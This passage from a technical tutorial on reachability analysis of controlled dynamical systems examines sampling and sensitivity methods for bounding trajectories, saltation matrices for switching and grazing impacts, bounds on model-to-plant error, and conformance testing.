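Bogomolov and colleagues divide the initial set into boxes, simulate from the centre $x_c$ of each and put a second box around the end state. They give two methods for choosing the size of this second box.

The sampling method needs only forward runs. It simulates from $N$ random starts in the initial box and finds, for each state variable $i$, the smallest constant $\ell_i$ for which

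$$|\xi_i(x_0,t)-\xi_i(x_c,t)| \;\le\; \ell_i\,\|x_0-x_c\|$$

at every sampled start. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference in any coordinate. If the initial box extends a distance $\rho$ from its centre, the new box extends $\ell_i\rho$ along axis $i$. The constant $\ell_i$ is an estimated Lipschitz constant, though only for comparisons with the centre.

The sensitivity method computes $S$ at each random start. It multiplies the absolute value of each entry by the corresponding half-width of the initial box, adds the products along each row, and keeps the largest sum for each row across the starts. For the running example's square of starts around $(0.2, 0)$, an exact $S$ gives the same box at $t=1$ as simulating from two corners did.

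| Result | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The sampling method's box contains the end states of most starts, at one chosen time | A theorem, for independent random starts and exact simulations |
| The sampling method's box contains the end states of all starts | A theorem that needs a Lipschitz constant, which the method can only estimate |
| The sensitivity method's box contains the end states | No theorem for nonlinear models |
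| The sensitivity matrix of connected units | Euler's method, without an error bound |
| The simulated trajectories in the experiments | An ordinary solver, without an error bound |

For $n$ state variables, a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\beta$, the claim about most starts requires

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac1\beta + n\right)$$

random starts in each box. Unlike DryVR's formula, this one allows for the constants that the method fits to the data. An error of 1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence takes 1,410 starts for two state variables and 2,042 for six. Bogomolov and colleagues used between 10 and 1,000 in their comparisons. With 100 starts and two state variables, the formula supports only a claim that at most 14 per cent of starts end outside the box.

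### Why the claim about all starts fails

To cover every start, the theorem requires the inequality for $\ell_i$ to hold with a margin $\gamma = \Lambda r$ at every sample. The constant $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the difference between the two sides can change as the start varies. The radius $r$ is large enough that a random start lands within $r$ of any given point of the box with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

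This version of the program almost never has a solution. Both sides of the inequality are zero at the centre, so the margin there is zero. It grows by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, so it is still below $\gamma$ at every start within $r$ of the centre. A single sample that close leaves the program with no solution. With the prescribed number of samples, the probability that none falls in this region is at most $\beta$, so at 99.9 per cent confidence the program has a solution in at most one run in 1,000. The experiments set the required margin to zero, which avoids the problem but gives up the claim about all starts.

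A simple repair adds $\Lambda r$ to the largest observed distance from the centre's end state in each coordinate, where $\Lambda$ is now a Lipschitz constant for the end state. In the running example, $\Lambda = 0.833$ for the position and 920 samples give $r = 0.02$, so the repair adds 0.017 to the box's half-width of 0.083. With six state variables whose initial ranges have the same width, reaching $r = 0.02$ would take more than 16 million samples.

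The repair still requires a valid Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. Bogomolov and colleagues estimate it, as in GoTube, by fitting an extreme-value distribution to maxima. Their maxima are the largest growth factors in batches of nearby pairs, and they use the distribution's finite upper endpoint as $\Lambda$. They acknowledge that the estimate converges only in the limit and has no accuracy guarantee for a finite sample. The fit also assumes that a finite constant exists.

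The sensitivity method has a different weakness. A start's displacement at time $t$ depends on the sensitivity at every point on the line between that start and the centre, and the largest sensitivity in a random sample may be lower than the values on that line. For $\dot x = -x^3$ with starts between 0 and 2, the method covers the stationary trajectory at 0 only if some sample lies below 0.47. One random start has a 76 per cent chance of missing that range, and ten have a 7 per cent chance of all missing it. Using several starts therefore makes the false proof from Donzé and Maler's estimate much less likely but does not rule it out.

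### The experiments

Bogomolov and colleagues first tested both methods on 100 stable and 100 unstable random linear systems. The sensitivity method found the Lipschitz constants almost exactly, as it should for linear systems. The sampling method's error fell with more samples, but the improvement slowed after about 80. In tests with one to six state variables, the running times of both methods grew exponentially with dimension.

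On nonlinear systems they compared the methods with Flow*, a tool that computes proven enclosures. For the Van der Pol oscillator with a large initial set, Flow* could not complete the five-second horizon, but both methods did. The sampling method gave larger sets than the sensitivity method and took considerably longer, mostly because it had to fit the constants. Flow* handled a spring pendulum and a seven-variable biological model only for small initial sets and short times, so they excluded both systems from the accuracy comparison.

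Like the GoTube experiments, that comparison measures the volume of a set and not how many trajectories it misses, so a set smaller than Flow*'s is not necessarily better. None of the systems had a neural-network controller, and the prototype solved the equations in Python. The procedure for connected units was tested separately on the two masses, and the one matrix entry plotted was almost indistinguishable from a standard solver's result.

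### Crossing a switching surface

The sensitivity equation assumes that the state follows one smooth law of motion. Many plants switch between laws, for instance when a robot's foot hits the ground. In *Saltation Matrices*, Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023) explain how to carry the sensitivity across such a switch.

Suppose that the state follows $\dot x = F_1(x)$ until it reaches a surface $h(x)=0$ at the point $x^*$, then jumps to $R(x^*)$ and follows $\dot x = F_2(x)$. Let $DR$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $R$ and $\nabla h$ the row vector of partial derivatives of $h$. At the moment of arrival, a neighbouring trajectory lies a small displacement $\delta$ away. It reaches the surface after a further time $s$, which is negative if it arrived first. To first order it moves by $F_1s$ in that time, so

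$$\nabla h\,(\delta + F_1 s) = 0, \qquad s = -\frac{\nabla h\,\delta}{\nabla h\,F_1}.$$

Just after its jump, the neighbour is at $R(x^*) + DR\,(\delta + F_1s)$. By then the first trajectory has followed the new law for a time $s$ and is at $R(x^*) + F_2s$. Subtracting the two positions and inserting $s$ gives the new displacement $\delta^+ = \Xi\,\delta$, with

$$\Xi = DR + \frac{(F_2 - DR\,F_1)\,\nabla h}{\nabla h\,F_1}.$$

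This is the saltation matrix, which changes the sensitivity matrix from $S$ to $\Xi S$ at the switch. The first term describes the jump in the state, and the second corrects for the difference in arrival times. If the state does not jump and the vector field has the same value on both sides of the surface, $\Xi$ is the identity, which is why a ReLU's corner leaves $S$ unchanged.

To see the correction at work, put a wall at position 3 in the running example and let the mass bounce back with half its speed. From the start $(2.5, 1.25)$ the controller stays saturated for the first second, so the force is $-1$. The mass hits the wall at $t=0.5$ with a speed of 0.75. Then

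$$DR = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Xi = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ -2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the mass starts 0.01 further to the right, the change at $t=1$ predicted with $\Xi$ is $-0.015$ in position and $-0.020$ in velocity, and an exact calculation agrees to three decimals. With $DR$ alone, the predicted changes are $+0.010$ and zero. The sign of the position change is wrong because $DR$ does not account for the mass bouncing earlier.

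*Salted Fisher Information for Hybrid Systems* (Odunlami, Netto and Lin, 2026) uses the same matrix to carry the effect of uncertain parameters, such as an inductance in a power converter, through switching events. C2E2 and DryVR do not need the matrix because they pass sets of states from one mode to the next.

The matrix compares the trajectories only after both have crossed. Between the two bounces, one mass moves right at about 0.75 and the other moves left at about 0.375, however close together they started, so the state at such a moment does not depend continuously on the initial state. Bogomolov and colleagues say that their sampling method suits models with mode switches only if this dependence is continuous. The model with this wall does not meet that condition. They leave the sensitivity method for models with mode switches to future work.

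### When a trajectory only grazes the surface

The formula for $\Xi$ divides by $\nabla h\,F_1$, the speed at which the trajectory approaches the surface. In the example with the wall, the lower left entry of $\Xi$ is $-1.5/w$ for an impact speed $w$, so its magnitude grows without limit as the impact gets gentler. At zero speed the trajectory grazes the surface and $\Xi$ is undefined.

The start $(2.5, 1)$ produces this case. The mass slows down, touches the wall at $t=1$ with zero speed and moves back. If it starts a distance $\delta$ further left, it never touches the wall, and its velocity at each time is unchanged. If it starts $\delta$ further right, it hits the wall at speed $\sqrt{2\delta}$, and after the bounce its velocity differs from the grazing trajectory's by $1.5\sqrt{2\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.01$ the difference is 0.21, or 21 times the change in the start. For $\delta = 0.0001$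 it is 0.021, or 212 times the change.

No matrix can describe both sides, and the growth factor is unbounded as $\delta$ shrinks. If the initial set contains a grazing start, there is therefore no finite Lipschitz constant after the impact. NExG's upper expansion bound and DryVR's exponential bound do not exist either, although a fit to sampled pairs would still produce a number. A discrepancy function in Fan and Mitra's sense can still exist, because it only has to tend to zero as the distance between the starts does, and the square root of that distance meets this requirement.

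Researchers who study impacting machines handle grazing with maps that contain a square-root term. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) traces the singular derivative to that term. *Discontinuous dynamics with grazing points* (2015) studies impact laws chosen so that the singularity cancels.

A force that jumps at the surface causes the same difficulty, even without a bounce. A neighbouring trajectory that goes a distance $\delta$ past the surface stays there for a time proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, and the different force acts on it throughout. But at a ReLU's corner, the two vector fields differ only in proportion to the depth past the surface, so the extra displacement is proportional to $\delta^{3/2}$. This is negligible next to $\delta$, so grazing the corner does not cause the difficulty.

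Under Model Exchange, a simulation unit outputs event indicators, which are numbers that change sign at a switch. If an indicator comes close to zero while hardly changing, the trajectory is near a grazing point and its sensitivity matrix is unreliable.

### When the model is not the plant

Even an exact sensitivity describes the model. Suppose that the model follows $\dot x = F(x)$ while the real closed loop follows $\dot y = F(y) + e(t)$, where the model error $e$ never exceeds $d$ in length. Both start from the same state. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the distance $z = \|y-x\|$ satisfies

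$$\dot z \;\le\; L z + d, \qquad z(0) = 0 .$$

An error made at time $\tau$ can grow by a factor of at most $e^{L(T-\tau)}$ before the time limit $T$. Adding up these contributions gives

$$z(T) \;\le\; \int_0^T d\,e^{L(T-\tau)}\,d\tau \;=\; \frac{d\,(e^{LT}-1)}{L}.$$

The argument also works if the matrix measure's rate replaces $L$. In the running example with $d = 0.01$ and $T = 1$, the Lipschitz constant of 3.70 bounds the deviation by 0.107, and the matrix measure bounds it by 0.010 while the controller stays unsaturated. The matrix measure's bound rises to 0.50 over 20 seconds, but in eigenvector coordinates, where the rate is negative, the deviation stays below 0.062 at all times.

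These numbers determine whether a proof about the model also holds for the machine. The earlier proof for the square of starts around $(0.2, 0)$ leaves a margin of 0.046 between the model's trajectories and the unsafe positions at $t=1$. With the matrix measure, the proof covers any machine with $d$ up to about 0.044, but with the Lipschitz constant it covers only $d$ up to 0.0043. The model ignores friction, and a drag force of 0.05 times the velocity would contribute an error of less than 0.009 on these trajectories, which only the matrix-measure bound can cover.

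The bound does not hold across a switching surface where the vector field or the state jumps. If the model's mass stops 0.001 short of the wall and the real mass would have gone 0.001 past it without the wall, only the real mass bounces, and their velocities then differ by 0.067.

### Estimating the model error by testing

Conformance testing compares a model with the machine it represents. An engineer runs the machine from a known state, gives the simulator the same state and inputs, and records how far their states diverge. To estimate $d$, the engineer can restart the simulator from each measured state, simulate a short interval, and divide the final mismatch by the interval's length.

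The choice of interval affects how accurately the test measures model error. Suppose the sensors of the running example are accurate to 0.001. Over an interval of 0.01 seconds, their errors alone can produce an apparent model error of 0.2, which is 20 times the $d$ in the example. Over half a second this falls to 0.004, but by then the controller has corrected part of the disturbance, so the test would measure only about half of a constant unmodelled push.

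Even with perfect sensors, the largest error in a finite test is only a lower bound on $d$. Suppose the track has a rough patch between positions 0.28 and 0.29. The mass crosses the patch only if it starts to the right of it, on it or just to its left. Ten runs from random starts in the square would all miss the patch about a third of the time, and the engineer would then set $d$ too low. As with the 459 safe simulations described earlier, independent random tests can support only a statistical claim, here that few starts produce an error larger than the largest observed. That claim applies only to the machine as tested, not after its bearings wear or its load changes.

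Bogomolov and colleagues plan to replace simulations with data from the physical machine. The sampling method would no longer depend on a model, but it would need many physical runs from controlled initial states. Sensor noise would also distort the growth factor measured for any pair of trajectories that start close together.

An engineer can also keep checking the assumption after deployment, using a monitor that repeats the comparison while the machine runs and hands control to a backup when the measured error exceeds $d$. The avoid claim then requires a proof that the backup is safe when started from every state in which it might take over, including states the machine reaches before the monitor detects the error.
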